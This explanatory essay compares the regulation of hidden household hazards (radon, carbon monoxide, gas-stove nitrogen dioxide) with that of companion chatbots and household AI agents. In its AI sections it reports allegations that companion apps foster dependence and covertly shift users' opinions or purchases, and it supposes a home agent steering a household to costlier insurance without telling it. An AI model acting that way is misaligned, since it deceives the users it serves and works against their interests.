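# Regulating Products That Cause Unnoticed Harm in the Home: Radon, Carbon Monoxide, Gas Appliances and Household AI

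## How a hazard builds up unnoticed in a home

Some household hazards harm people who cannot notice them. Radon, a radioactive gas, seeps into houses from the soil. Faulty boilers and heaters give off carbon monoxide. Gas stoves, and heaters that release their exhaust into the room, add nitrogen dioxide (NO2) to the air. People breathe these gases for hours a day, often at levels too low to make them feel ill, and some of the damage appears only years later.

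People disagree about what regulators should do. Some think regulators should tell households about the hazard and let them decide. Others think regulators should require manufacturers and builders to build protection into the appliance or the building. The strictest view is that regulators should keep the worst products out of homes altogether. Regulators now face the same choice about a newer kind of household product, AI systems that people talk to for company or that run errands for the household, because critics allege that these also do slow harm that users fail to notice.

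A single gas can cause both acute and cumulative harm. Acute harm follows soon after one heavy exposure, as when a blocked flue poisons a family overnight. Cumulative harm grows with repeated exposure and may not appear until long afterwards.

### How the gases get in and what they do to the body

Carbon monoxide forms when a fuel that contains carbon burns without enough air. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2010) identifies faulty, badly installed, poorly maintained or poorly ventilated heating and cooking appliances as the most important indoor source in developed countries. The gas has no colour, smell or taste and does not irritate. It passes from the lungs into the blood, where it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. It attaches about as fast as oxygen does, but the bond is about 245 times as strong, so the share of haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide (the carboxyhaemoglobin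 level) rises during exposure. Carbon monoxide also makes the remaining haemoglobin release oxygen less readily, so the tissues receive less of the oxygen the blood still carries.

A healthy body compensates for carbon monoxide at first. Blood flow to the brain rises with the carboxyhaemoglobin level, and WHO reports that the brain's metabolism stays constant until that level approaches 20 per cent. The person may therefore notice little while the level climbs. Symptoms include headache, dizziness, nausea and confusion, and they appear mostly in winter, when heaters run and influenza circulates. Doctors may mistake them for influenza, migraine, gastroenteritis or drunkenness, according to the case report *Abnormal fingernail beds following carbon monoxide poisoning*. Roughly a third of non-fatal cases are thought to go undiagnosed, according to another case report, *Accidental carbon monoxide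 poisoning presenting without a history of exposure*. A blood test can detect the poisoning, but carboxyhaemoglobin may have fallen too low to measure by the time a patient reaches a doctor, according to *Isolated symmetrical bilateral basal ganglia T2 hyperintensity in carbon monoxide poisoning*. Some patients who seem to have recovered relapse two or three weeks later with neurological and psychiatric symptoms.

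Radon is a gas that forms when uranium in rock and soil decays through a chain of other elements. Its most common form has a half-life of 3.82 days, according to the review *Experimental Setups for In Vitro Studies on Radon Exposure in Mammalian Cells*, which is long enough for it to travel more than a metre through soil. Differences in pressure between the soil and the air above drive it upwards. Outdoors it disperses to levels of little concern, but it also enters houses through cracks in the foundation and gaps around pipes, and it accumulates if the building is poorly ventilated. Like carbon monoxide, it has no colour, smell or taste.

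Radon itself does little damage, since people breathe most of it out again. The harm comes from the solid elements it decays into, chiefly polonium-218 and polonium-214, which settle on the lining of the bronchi and decay there. Each decay releases an alpha particle, which travels only about 40 to 70 micrometres in tissue, or one to two layers of cells, according to *Post-seismic indoor radon exposure in ground-floor gyms* (2026). It deposits all its energy in that small space, breaking DNA in dense clusters. The person feels nothing, and if a damaged cell turns cancerous, the tumour usually appears decades later. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, notes that only a test of the indoor air reveals the level. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises owners to act at 4 picocuries per litre (148 becquerels per cubic metre), which it calls the action level.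 It also suggests that people consider remedial work from 2 picocuries per litre, because there is no known safe level.

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) can form in a home without a faulty appliance or uranium in the ground. The heat of any flame makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide, part of which then oxidises to NO2, so good maintenance does not prevent it. Traynor, Girman and colleagues (1983), in *Indoor Air Pollution Due to Emissions from Unvented Gas-Fired Space Heaters*, bought eight heaters, adjusted each for the lowest carbon monoxide output they could, and still measured an average of 14.1 micrograms of NO2 per kilojoule of gas burned.

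EPA's *Nitrogen Dioxide's Impact on Indoor Air Quality* describes the gas as a highly reactive, corrosive oxidant. Nitrogen dioxide dissolves poorly in water, so much of it passes the moist upper airways and inflames tissue deep in the lung. People with asthma are especially vulnerable. When WHO (2021) revised its air quality guidelines, it accepted that short-term exposure causes respiratory effects. It based the long-term limit on mortality studies and rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate.

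### What sets the level in a room

The same arithmetic governs all three gases. Girman, Allen and colleagues (1983), in *Pollutant-Emission Rates from Unvented Gas-fired Space Heaters*, set it out at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in a study for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for the safety of household goods. Take a house of volume V. A source adds E milligrams of gas an hour. Ventilation replaces the indoor air a times an hour, bringing in outdoor air at concentration C₀ and carrying indoor air out. Chemical reactions and contact with surfaces remove some of the gas as well, at a rate k. The indoor concentration C then changes at the rate

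dC/dt = aC₀ + E/V − (a + k)C

The more gas the air holds, the more leaves each hour, so C rises until losses match supply. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the steady state:

C = (aC₀ + E/V) / (a + k)

For a gas that does not react (k = 0), and counting only what the indoor source adds, this reduces to

C = E/(aV)

Halving the ventilation doubles the concentration, as does doubling the source or moving the same appliance into a house half the size. The formula assumes that the air mixes fully and that the rates stay constant, which is never quite true in a real house.

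A gas stove in a household that cooks a great deal makes a useful example. Kashtan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating indoor and outdoor nitrogen dioxide exposures in US homes nationally*, modelled cooking at the 95th percentile of stove use and put emissions at 199 milligrams of NO2 a day, or 8.3 milligrams an hour averaged over day and night. They also calculated a mean air exchange rate for American homes of 0.74 an hour. For the volume, take the single-storey research house in which Traynor and colleagues tested their heaters, which held 240 cubic metres of air. Then

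C = 8.3 / (0.74 × 240) = 0.047 mg/m³, or 47 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³)

WHO's guideline for the annual average is 10 µg/m³, so the stove alone would exceed it almost five times over.

That figure is too high, though, because reactions indoors also remove NO2. Kashtan and colleagues assumed that they do so at a rate of 0.86 an hour, which is faster than ventilation removes it in the average house. Adding this rate to the ventilation rate gives 8.3 / ((0.74 + 0.86) × 240), or about 22 µg/m³. The table repeats both calculations for the lowest and highest ventilation rates in the research house, which the Berkeley team varied by opening doors and windows between half a centimetre and about three centimetres.

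| Air changes per hour | NO2 from the stove by C = E/(aV), µg/m³ | NO2 from the stove with indoor removal (k = 0.86), µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 96 | 28 |
| 0.74 | 47 | 22 |
| 1.14 | 30 | 17 |

Every entry exceeds WHO's annual guideline. Ventilation reduces NO2 less than the simple formula implies. Tripling the air supply cuts the simple formula's result by two thirds, but the fuller formula's by only about two fifths. The simple formula is right for carbon monoxide because it hardly reacts indoors.

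How much a household uses its stove matters as much as ventilation. At the median level of stove use, 31 milligrams a day, the fuller formula gives only 3.4 µg/m³ at average ventilation, well below the guideline. Kashtan and colleagues simulated 24 floor plans room by room and got almost the same results, with 1.7 parts per billion (about 3 µg/m³) for the median household and 10.3 parts per billion (about 20 µg/m³) for a heavy-use household. Outdoor air adds to both figures. They estimated that outdoor sources alone put about 77 per cent of Americans over the WHO guideline, so switching to an electric stove would bring only some homes below it.

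Measurements in lived-in homes show a larger gap between gas and electric stoves than the median calculation suggests. In *Characterizing household air pollutant concentrations associated with an electrification program* (2026), a field study of rural homes in California's San Joaquin Valley, the median level over 48 hours was 16.0 parts per billion with a gas stove and 6.0 with an electric one. The difference, about 19 µg/m³, is close to the result for the heavy cook, though some of it may reflect other differences between the homes.

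Averages also leave out short peaks. Kashtan and colleagues estimate that one burner on a typical setting emits 48 milligrams of NO2 an hour. If it were left on in the example house, the NO2 level would settle at 125 µg/m³, with about four fifths of the rise in the first hour. With two burners left on, the level would settle at 250 µg/m³, above WHO's one-hour limit of 200. The gas also spreads beyond the kitchen. Rob Jackson, the senior researcher on a study of homes in several US states, told Stanford University (2024) that he had not expected bedroom levels to pass health benchmarks within an hour of stove use and stay above them for hours after the stove was off.

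An unvented gas heater burns more gas than a stove and runs for longer, so it produces higher levels of nitrogen dioxide. Traynor and colleagues tested four heaters in a 240-cubic-metre house and projected steady-state levels of 0.40 to 1.46 parts per million, roughly 770 to 2,800 µg/m³. The heaters were on sale in 1981, and manufacturers have since had to meet stricter emission standards.

Radon fits the formula too, with the soil as the source. Radioactive decay removes less than one per cent of the radon an hour, about a hundredth of what average ventilation removes, so k hardly matters. But E can change with ventilation. Soil gas enters because of pressure differences, so an extractor fan that lowers the pressure indoors can draw in more radon while it clears the air.

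How alarming these concentrations should look depends on the benchmark. The heavy cook's 22 µg/m³ is more than twice the WHO guideline and just over Canada's long-term guideline of 20, but about a fifth of the EPA's long-term standard of 53 parts per billion (some 100 µg/m³), which applies only outdoors. According to the Weld County, Colorado, health department's page *Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2)*, no agreed standard exists for NO2 in indoor air.

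### Three ways to be invisible

All these hazards are described as invisible, a word that covers three separate problems: people may be unable to sense the hazard, the damage may come long after the exposure, and it may be impossible to trace any one person's illness to its cause. The gases differ in all three respects.

| Gas | Do the senses register it? | Is the damage delayed? | Can a single case be traced? |
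|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | No, at any level | Mostly not: it follows within hours, though some patients relapse weeks later | Often, if someone tests the blood or the air in time |
| Radon | No, at any level | Yes, usually by decades | No |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Only at high levels | Partly: irritation comes within hours, chronic disease over years | Rarely |

Nitrogen dioxide has a pungent smell, but according to WHO's 2010 chapter on the gas, people can smell it only at about 188 µg/m³ or more, nearly nineteen times the annual guideline. A cook may smell it at the stove during a long meal, but nobody can smell it at the average level that the guideline addresses.

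It is also hard to trace one person's illness to a household hazard. A lung tumour caused by radon looks to a doctor much like one caused by smoking, and a child with asthma may react to pollen, dust mites, a cold or the stove. Researchers can show only that illness is more common among exposed people. The US National Academy of Sciences wrote in 1981 that epidemiology could at best demonstrate an association, not causality. Haik and Hinderaker, who worked for the utility Northern States Power, repeated the sentence with added emphasis in *The Impact of Indoor Air Quality on the Gas Industry* (1984), which they wrote for the gas industry's lawyers. That standard would make cumulative harm almost impossible to prove. Health authorities no longer hold to it, as WHO's more recent judgement that NO2 causes respiratory effects shows.

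People can't see, smell or taste carbon monoxide, but it usually causes harm quickly and leaves evidence for a while, so an alarm is a suitable safeguard. Radon is also undetectable by the senses, but its harm develops slowly and leaves little evidence of the cause.

### Products the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Fuel-burning appliances are partly credence goods. Of the eight heaters that Traynor and colleagues tested, five gave off less than 30 micrograms of carbon monoxide per kilojoule of gas, while one of the other three gave off as much as 165. The owners would have felt much the same warmth from each. Range hoods that filter the air and return it to the kitchen have the same problem. Kashtan and colleagues cite measurements in which such hoods removed most of the NO2 they captured when new but only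 20 per cent after several weeks. The fan still runs, and the cook cannot judge the NO2 from the steam or the smell of frying.

When buyers cannot notice a hazard, competition puts less pressure on manufacturers to reduce it. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to spend money on a cleaner burner if doing so does not easily win customers and it loses none by saving the money. Someone else has to measure the hazard for buyers or set a standard in advance.

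Radon belongs in this comparison even though it is not a manufactured product. The house is a product, and builders, sellers and landlords all make decisions that affect how much radon the occupants breathe. A family can live in a house for thirty years without learning that its radon level is high. With no manufacturer to regulate, American authorities have relied heavily on telling people about radon and urging them to test for it. This makes radon an unusually clear case for judging whether informing households is enough. The EPA attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon.

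### Household AI and the regulator's tools

A companion app is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. A home agent is an AI system that acts for the household, such as by buying groceries, managing a calendar or controlling the heating and locks. Critics allege that these products may slowly make users dependent on them, reduce the time users spend with other people, shift their opinions or purchases without their noticing, and collect an intimate record of life in the home. The evidence on these harms is much newer than the evidence on household gases.

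A chatbot is more noticeable than radon because the user reads every message, but the user may not notice the combined effect of a thousand messages. Home agents also have a strong credence element, meaning that users often can't judge the quality of the work even after it is done. A household that asks an agent to find the best insurance policy sees the policy the agent chose, but generally can't tell whether a better one existed or whether a commercial arrangement influenced the choice.

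Regulators have six main tools for hazards of this kind:

- Notice: telling people about the hazard. Many US states require home sellers to disclose what they know about radon in the property.
- Testing: measuring the hazard in a particular home, as with a radon kit.
- Design standards: rules about how manufacturers or builders make the product. The CPSC required unvented gas heaters to carry an oxygen depletion sensor, which shuts the heater off when oxygen in the room falls too low.
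- Alarms: devices that warn people when a level becomes dangerous. Since 2005 Vermont has required carbon monoxide alarms near bedrooms in new homes and in homes that change hands, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *U.S. State CO Risk Assessment Report*.
- Bans: keeping a class of product off the market, or out of certain buildings.
- Liability: making whoever is responsible pay for the injury. ELI recommends that states give tenants legal recourse when landlords leave a radon hazard in place.

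Notice and testing fit the view that households should choose for themselves, while design standards fit the view that protection should come with the product. Alarms fall between the two, because many places require them but the people who hear them still have to act. Liability can support any of the three views, but it usually requires an injured person to show what caused the injury. A family poisoned by carbon monoxide can sometimes do that with a prompt blood test and a boiler inspection, but a lung cancer patient who spent decades in a house with high radon almost never can.

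## The case for informing households and leaving them the choice

People who want regulators to inform households and leave them the choice argue first that risk varies between homes. Two neighbouring houses can have very different radon levels, as the US General Accounting Office noted in *Hazards of Indoor Radon* (1986). In *Analysis of Benefits and Costs of Radon Reduction Strategies*, written for the EPA, Krop, Bowles and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in 15 American homes is above the action level. They assume that testing costs $169 a home, so finding one such home takes fifteen tests on average and costs about $2,500. That is more than the $1,826 they assume for installing a pipe and fan to fix it. Nitrogen dioxide levels vary too, depending on how much the household cooks.

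Households also differ in how much they gain from a radon repair. Krop and colleagues expect that most of the lung cancers a repair prevents would have appeared at least 20 years after the work. A couple in their eighties therefore gains little from a fan that costs about $206 a year to run, while parents with a baby gain a good deal. Smokers gain more than non-smokers because smoking multiplies the risk from radon. Householders can weigh their own ages and smoking habits, which a regulator does not know.

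To enforce a radon limit in private houses, officials would have to enter them and check how families live. A radon test means leaving a device in the lowest lived-in room, with the windows shut for at least twelve hours beforehand. Many people who accept inspectors in restaurants and factories would refuse them at home.

The last argument is that mandatory costs take a larger share of income from poorer households. A $1,826 repair takes 6 per cent of a year's income from a household on $30,000 and 0.6 per cent from one on $300,000. A ban on a type of appliance works similarly, since everyone must buy whatever remains on the market, and some must also pay an electrician to rewire the kitchen. Peter Feldman, acting chairman of the CPSC, made the case for household choice bluntly in 2025. He told the conservative Washington Free Beacon, for its article *Trump Admin Formally Ends Biden's War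 on Gas Stoves*, that government has "no business telling American families how to cook their meals".

These arguments differ in strength. Because homes vary, it makes sense to test before repairing, but that is a weak argument for making testing optional. Krop and colleagues calculate that testing two million homes at random and fixing most of those with a problem would return between $7 and $15 for every dollar, even though most tests would find nothing. The cost to poor households is as much an argument for subsidies as for leaving them the choice. Many of these households also rent, so their landlord chooses the stove and decides whether to install a fan. The objection to inspectors is harder to answer, at least for people who own the homes they live in.

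### How the United States came to rely on advice

In late 1984 a worker at a nuclear power plant in eastern Pennsylvania set off the plant's radiation detectors. Investigators traced the contamination to his house, where radon reached up to 130 times the federal exposure standard for uranium mines. The house stood on the Reading Prong, a rock formation that runs through Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York. State officials tested 2,690 other homes on the formation and found 44 per cent above 4 picocuries per litre. In Clinton, New Jersey, all 71 homes they tested exceeded that level, five of them by a factor of about 250 or more.

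Nobody knew how typical these places were. Terradex, a private testing firm, had nearly 40,000 measurements from around the country, and 30 per cent were above 4 picocuries, but its clients had tested for various reasons and not systematically. *EPA takes stand on radon* (Cox and Miro, 1990) reported that by 1990 the EPA's deputy administrator was telling Congress that about 10 per cent of homes might exceed that level. The EPA's national survey then lowered the estimate to one in 15, which Krop and colleagues still use.

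The federal government first relied on voluntary action against radon at least partly because it had little power to do more than advise, whatever anyone thought about free choice. The Clean Air Act gave the EPA no specific responsibility for air inside homes, and GAO found no clear authority in any other statute for regulating radon or paying to remove it. So in 1986 the EPA and the Centers for Disease Control published *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*. It advised householders to act within weeks or consider moving out temporarily if levels reached 200 picocuries per litre, within months if they were between 20 and 200, and within a few years if they were between 4 and 20.

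Congress could have supplied that power, and in the Indoor Radon Abatement Act of 1988 it chose not to. The goal it set was ambitious: under the U.S. Code's *Indoor Radon Abatement* subchapter, indoor air should be "as free of radon as the ambient air outside of buildings". The means were much milder. Congress told the EPA to

- update the *Citizen's Guide*, with a series of action levels and the risk at each;
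- write model construction standards for new buildings and encourage the bodies that write building codes to adopt them;
- run a voluntary scheme for rating the firms that test for radon and remove it;
- give states grants of up to $10 million a year in total, covering at most 75 per cent of a state's costs in the first year, 60 in the second and 50 in the third.

Congress also asked the EPA to study whether testing firms should have to prove their competence, but it did not require homeowners to test or to act on a high result. Homes are still far from the goal. The EPA reports that outdoor air averages 0.4 picocuries per litre, while the average American home has about three times as much and a home at the action level has ten times as much.

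### Why 4 picocuries is a compromise

The EPA has never claimed that 4 picocuries per litre is safe. In February 1986 it told a House subcommittee that it had weighed economic as well as health factors in choosing the number. Engineering also mattered, and the first *Citizen's Guide* warned households that reducing radon below that level could be difficult and sometimes impossible. In the EPA's trial repairs of 18 Pennsylvania homes, the work cost between $4,300 and $15,700 a house, and a method that succeeded in one home often failed in another.

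Considerable risk remains at the action level of 4 picocuries. In 1986 the EPA estimated that 13 to 50 of every 1,000 people who spent their lives at that level would die of lung cancer as a result. Krop and colleagues put the lifetime risk at the average level of 1.25 picocuries at 3 to 8 in 1,000, depending on the risk model. They assume that risk is proportional to exposure, so the risk at the action level would be 4/1.25 times as high, or about 10 to 26 in 1,000. Both estimates combine smokers, who bear most of the risk, with non-smokers.

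Repairs have since become cheaper and better. Krop and colleagues assume that a repaired house falls to 1 picocurie per litre, and cite a field study in which repaired houses averaged 0.8. For each of three action levels, they calculated the effect of testing two million existing homes over 20 years and repairing 85 per cent of those above the level. The last column, calculated here from their rounded totals, gives the return on only the extra money each stricter level requires.

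| Action level (pCi/L) | Lung cancer deaths avoided | Cost, $ billion | Return per dollar overall | Return per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,113 | 1.4 | $10.08 | – |
| 2.7 | 7,160 | 3.0 | $6.79 | about $3.60 |
| 2.0 | 8,436 | 4.4 | $5.42 | about $2.60 |

Of the three levels, 4 gives the greatest return per dollar. Spending for as long as the benefits exceed the costs would mean setting the level at 2 or lower, but the EPA has no plans to lower it. Much of the return comes from valuing each death avoided at about $11.2 million. The 85 per cent figure is also an assumption, because nobody has data on how many households make repairs after a bad test. Experiments on radon warnings only partly fill that gap.

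Another limitation of the action level is that most radon exposure seems to occur below it. Krop and colleagues describe radon levels across homes as log-normal, with many low values and a few very high ones, a mean of 1.25 picocuries and a standard deviation of 1.85. On that distribution, about 5 per cent of homes are above the action level of 4 picocuries, slightly fewer than the survey found, and they account for about 29 per cent of total exposure. If risk is proportional to exposure, roughly seven in ten radon deaths occur among people whose homes test below that level, and who may well take a result of 3 as good news.

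Critics told Congress in 1990 that the level was too high, and Congress instructed the EPA to "de-emphasize" it. Other authorities have set different levels. WHO recommended in 2009 that countries set their reference level at 100 becquerels per cubic metre if they can, and no higher than 300. The European Union's 2013 radiation protection directive set a ceiling of 300 and let each member state choose its own level within that limit. British authorities advise householders to act at 200 and to aim for less than 100.

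| Authority | Level, Bq/m³ | Same level, pCi/L | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 100, and no more than 300 | 2.7, and no more than 8.1 | Recommendation to governments |
| United States | 148 | 4.0 | Advice to households; consider repairs from 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 200, with a target of 100 | 5.4, with a target of 2.7 | Advice to households |
| European Union | No more than 300 | 8.1 | Limit on the level a member state may set |

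The American action level for radon is stricter than the British one and looser than the one WHO prefers. EPA defends it partly by citing WHO's own advice that countries with a radon programme should get more homes tested and fixed before they lower the level. This is sensible, because a strict level that few people test for saves fewer lives than a looser one that most people act on. But it makes the American approach depend on how well the government informs households.

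### Who pays for the information

In its budget for 2026, the White House asked Congress to end the state radon grants because responsibility for funding local radon work "is best placed with states and localities", as the Indoor Environments Association (2025), the radon industry's trade body, reported. It also proposed to end the EPA's own radon programme, which had received about $3.1 million in 2025, and to have other indoor air and radiation programmes take over the work required by law. The budget would have cut total funding for indoor air and radiation from $27.4 million to $16.5 million.

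Congress refused to end the grants and gave them $9.13 million for 2026, the same as in 2024 and 2025, according to budget charts from ECOS (2026), the association of state environmental agencies. The White House tried again in April 2026 with its budget for 2027, adding that many grant programmes "are mature or have accomplished their purpose" (quoted in Indoor Environments Association, 2026). House appropriators again disagreed, at least about the larger group of grants that includes radon. The White House had requested $101 million for the group, and in May a House subcommittee proposed $1.11 billion, slightly more than the year before (later chart from ECOS, 2026). The full committee reported its bill on 5 June (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

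The argument for leaving radon to the states is reasonable. In the Terradex data, 47 per cent of measurements in the north-east were above the action level, against about 4 per cent in the north-west, so a programme designed in Washington may suit neither region. States already pay at least half the cost by the third year of a grant. The claim that the programmes have accomplished their purpose is much weaker, because one home in 15 still exceeds the action level. The trade body has an interest in the grants, since its members sell tests and repairs, but it makes a fair point that 45 state programmes rely on them and that fewer than half the states license or otherwise oversee radon firms.

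The grants and the EPA's programme together came to only about $12 million in 2025, less than four cents per American. People who prefer informed choice to regulation should support this spending, because households cannot make sensible choices about a gas they have never heard of.

### The gas stove inquiry

The CPSC's experience with gas stoves shows how quickly a debate about informing households can become a fight about bans. In January 2023 Richard Trumka Jr., one of its commissioners, called gas stoves a "hidden hazard" and said that a ban on making or importing them was an option (Fortune, 2023). Republicans, the gas industry and some Democrats objected strongly. The chairman, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, replied that the commission was not looking to ban the stoves.

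The commission voted 3–1 to publish the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Chronic Hazards Associated With Gas Ranges* (2023), with Feldman, then an ordinary commissioner, casting the only vote against. The notice, dated 7 March 2023, gave the public until 8 May to reply. It covered chemical harm from long-term exposure and left out carbon monoxide poisoning and fires. The commission asked how long people cook, what stoves emit over time, how well different hoods work and what illnesses researchers have linked to gas cooking. It also asked about possible remedies, including emission limits, a requirement to sell hoods with stoves, and labels telling buyers about the hazards.

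In its reply, the American Gas Association argued that research had not provided sufficient or consistent evidence that gas stoves cause chronic harm. In a letter to Hoehn-Saric published by the Senate Commerce Committee, opponents described the inquiry as a step towards a ban.

Feldman became acting chairman in January 2025 and soon declared the review over. That August the commission confirmed in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) that it would not regulate the stoves' emissions or ban them. It cited President Trump's commitment to Americans' freedom to choose their appliances and attributed the earlier proposal for a ban to "climate ideology".

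The commission did not assess the health evidence in that statement or in the CPSC (2025) press release of the same day. It also did not consider a label. Someone who believes in informed choice could welcome the end of any prospect of a ban and still regret that omission, because a label leaves the buyer free to choose gas. Colorado legislators have since written their own label requirement.

### Adults, chatbots and notices

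The case for leaving companion apps to their users rests on similar reasoning. Some people chat for ten minutes before bed and others for six hours a day. An adult may decide that talking to software is a good use of an evening, just as another may decide to watch television. Some lonely people get real comfort from these apps, and a restriction would fall hardest on those with the fewest people to talk to, much as an appliance ban falls hardest on those with the least money. Policing what adults discuss with a companion would also require a regulator or the company to read intimate conversations, which is at least as intrusive as a visit from a radon inspector. On this view, the state should make sure that users know what they are talking to and then leave the choice to them.

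New York and California have largely followed that approach for adults. New York acted first, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes. Legislators included its law in the 2025 state budget, and it took effect on 5 November 2025. The State Senate publishes the main provisions as *Definitions* (2025), *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and *Notifications* (2025). Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, said the law was meant to protect vulnerable users from the risks of relying on digital company over people they can trust. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, after votes of 33–3 in the Senate and 59–1 in the Assembly, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

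| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions |
| Products exempt | Customer service; tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help; internal business tools | Customer service, business, research and technical tools; video game characters that stick to the game and avoid sensitive topics; voice-assistant speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion |
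| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | For every user, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a continuing one | For anyone whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead, and for every user the operator knows to be a minor |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address such talk, and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline | Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing such content, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol online |
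| Further rules for minors | None | For known minors, a default reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit images or encouragement; for all users, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Reporting | None | From 1 July 2027, a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals and the protocols in place, without personal data; the office publishes the data |
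| Enforcement | The Attorney General; penalties go to a suicide prevention fund | Anyone injured by a violation may sue for a court order, legal fees and the larger of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

California's operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. Complying with SB 243 does not excuse them from duties under other laws.

Neither state limits how long an adult may talk to a companion or how affectionate the companion may be. The main exception to this hands-off approach is the crisis protocol, which an operator must have to offer the product at all. The states differ more on the notice. New York requires a daily reminder even for someone who has used the same companion for a year, while California requires none for an adult who plainly knows that the companion is software.

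Either notice may add little to what users know. A radon test gives a family new information about their house, but most users of a companion app already know that it is a machine. They may not know how much their hours of use have grown over time, or whether they see their friends less often, and neither law requires the operator to tell them.

Home agents mostly fall outside both laws. New York exempts tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, such as an assistant that pays bills and orders groceries. California exempts ordinary smart speakers and defines the products it covers in terms of social needs and relationships. An agent could steer a household towards more expensive insurance without breaching either law or telling the household.

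## The case for building protection into the product

In the 1970s a family with a faulty gas heater had little chance of noticing the carbon monoxide it gave off, and many of the people the gas killed were asleep. People who want regulators to require built-in protection start from cases like this. They point out that the manufacturer, unlike the buyer, knows how the burner works and can test what happens when it runs for hours in a closed room. They conclude that the manufacturer should fit a safeguard that works whether or not anyone in the house is paying attention.

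A safeguard fitted at the factory also requires only one decision, rather than millions by users every cold evening. In 1978 the CPSC advised owners of gas heaters without a flue to keep the room well ventilated, and to turn the heater off and open a window at the first headache. People who are cold and short of money will not reliably open a window, and someone asleep cannot act on a headache.

### From a proposed ban to a two-dollar sensor

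In February 1978 the CPSC proposed to ban unvented gas space heaters. A Missouri consumer group had petitioned for a safety standard and warning labels on all space heaters, but the commission concluded that only the unvented gas type posed an unreasonable risk. According to CPSC's *Commission Proposes Ban On Unvented Gas Space Heaters* (1978), these heaters had been involved in at least 60 deaths since 1973. Between 7 and 10 million were in use, many in the homes of elderly and poor people in the South and Southwest, where winters are too mild to justify central heating. Only three companies made them, and all three also made vented heaters, so the commission expected little hardship for the industry.

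Most of the 280 comments opposed the ban. Some people warned that owners would keep worn-out heaters running to avoid buying expensive vented ones, or would plug electric heaters into wiring that could not carry the load. CPSC (1978) estimated that switching would cost households $25 to $40 a year on natural gas and $52 to $67 on liquid petroleum gas. That August the commission gave itself 90 more days to study two devices that might make a ban unnecessary. One would turn the heater off when the room reached 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38°C). The other was the oxygen depletion sensor, which European manufacturers already used.

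The temperature limiter did not deal adequately with carbon monoxide in tests by CPSC staff and the National Bureau of Standards. The sensor looked better, and CPSC estimated that it would cost the manufacturer about two dollars. CPSC decided to drop the ban and write a standard instead. It proposed that every new unvented gas heater carry a sensor and a permanent warning about carbon monoxide. The 7.6 million heaters already in homes would stay as they were.

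The sensor was very cheap for the number of deaths it could prevent, even on the lower of the commission's two figures. By August 1978 the commission had counted at least 73 deaths since 1973, or about 13 a year, but when it proposed the standard it gave a figure of about 70 a year. Fitting sensors to as many heaters as were then in use would have cost about $15 million. If a heater lasts ten years and the sensor prevents every death, each death avoided would cost $22,000 on the higher figure and about $117,000 on the lower. The sensor would still have been cheap if it prevented only half the deaths.

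The mandatory standard took effect at the end of 1981, and within eighteen months the commission had begun to repeal it. One reason was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state and local law on the same matter. Some places had stricter rules, including bans, and by 1983 the commission had received 23 applications for exemption from state and local governments. Meanwhile, the American Gas Association and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had produced a voluntary standard that required the sensor and also covered fires and contact burns. CPSC's *Commission Votes On Safety Standard* (1983) reports a staff forecast that over 95 per cent of heaters made or imported that year would meet it.

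In August 1984 the commissioners voted 3–2 to revoke the mandatory standard. The law allowed this only if the rule was "not reasonably necessary" to reduce an unreasonable risk. The majority relied on compliance by 95 to 100 per cent of manufacturers (CPSC, 1984) and on the commission's remaining power to remove heaters without sensors from the market. The chairman, Nancy Harvey Steorts, voted against, fearing that unscrupulous manufacturers would bring in unsafe heaters and that buyers would wrongly assume the federal rule still protected them. Vice Chairman Saundra Brown Armstrong also dissented. She thought the case for repeal rested largely on speculation.

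Armstrong had a point, since manufacturers' compliance while the law required the sensors could not show what they would do afterwards. Manufacturers do still fit the sensors, under the ANSI standard, but the industry adopted them only after the government threatened a ban. Commissioner Sam Zagoria, who favoured repeal, understood that manufacturers abroad had used such sensors since 1956, in over 30 million heaters, without a recorded death. He thought American companies should have moved sooner, although he put the delay down partly to doubts about the technology.

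### What the sensor does and does not catch

The sensor is a small pilot flame burning next to a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that generates a weak electric current when hot. The current holds the gas valve open. As oxygen in the room runs low, the pilot flame becomes unstable and lifts away from the thermocouple, which cools. The current drops, the valve closes and the heater goes out, without anyone having to hear an alarm. Manufacturers adjust the pilot so that the heater shuts off before oxygen falls below about 18 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent in fresh air.

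An oxygen sensor is a useful indirect check for carbon monoxide because a flame short of oxygen burns its fuel less completely and produces more carbon monoxide. But a dirty or badly adjusted burner can give off carbon monoxide in a room with plenty of oxygen, and the sensor will not react.

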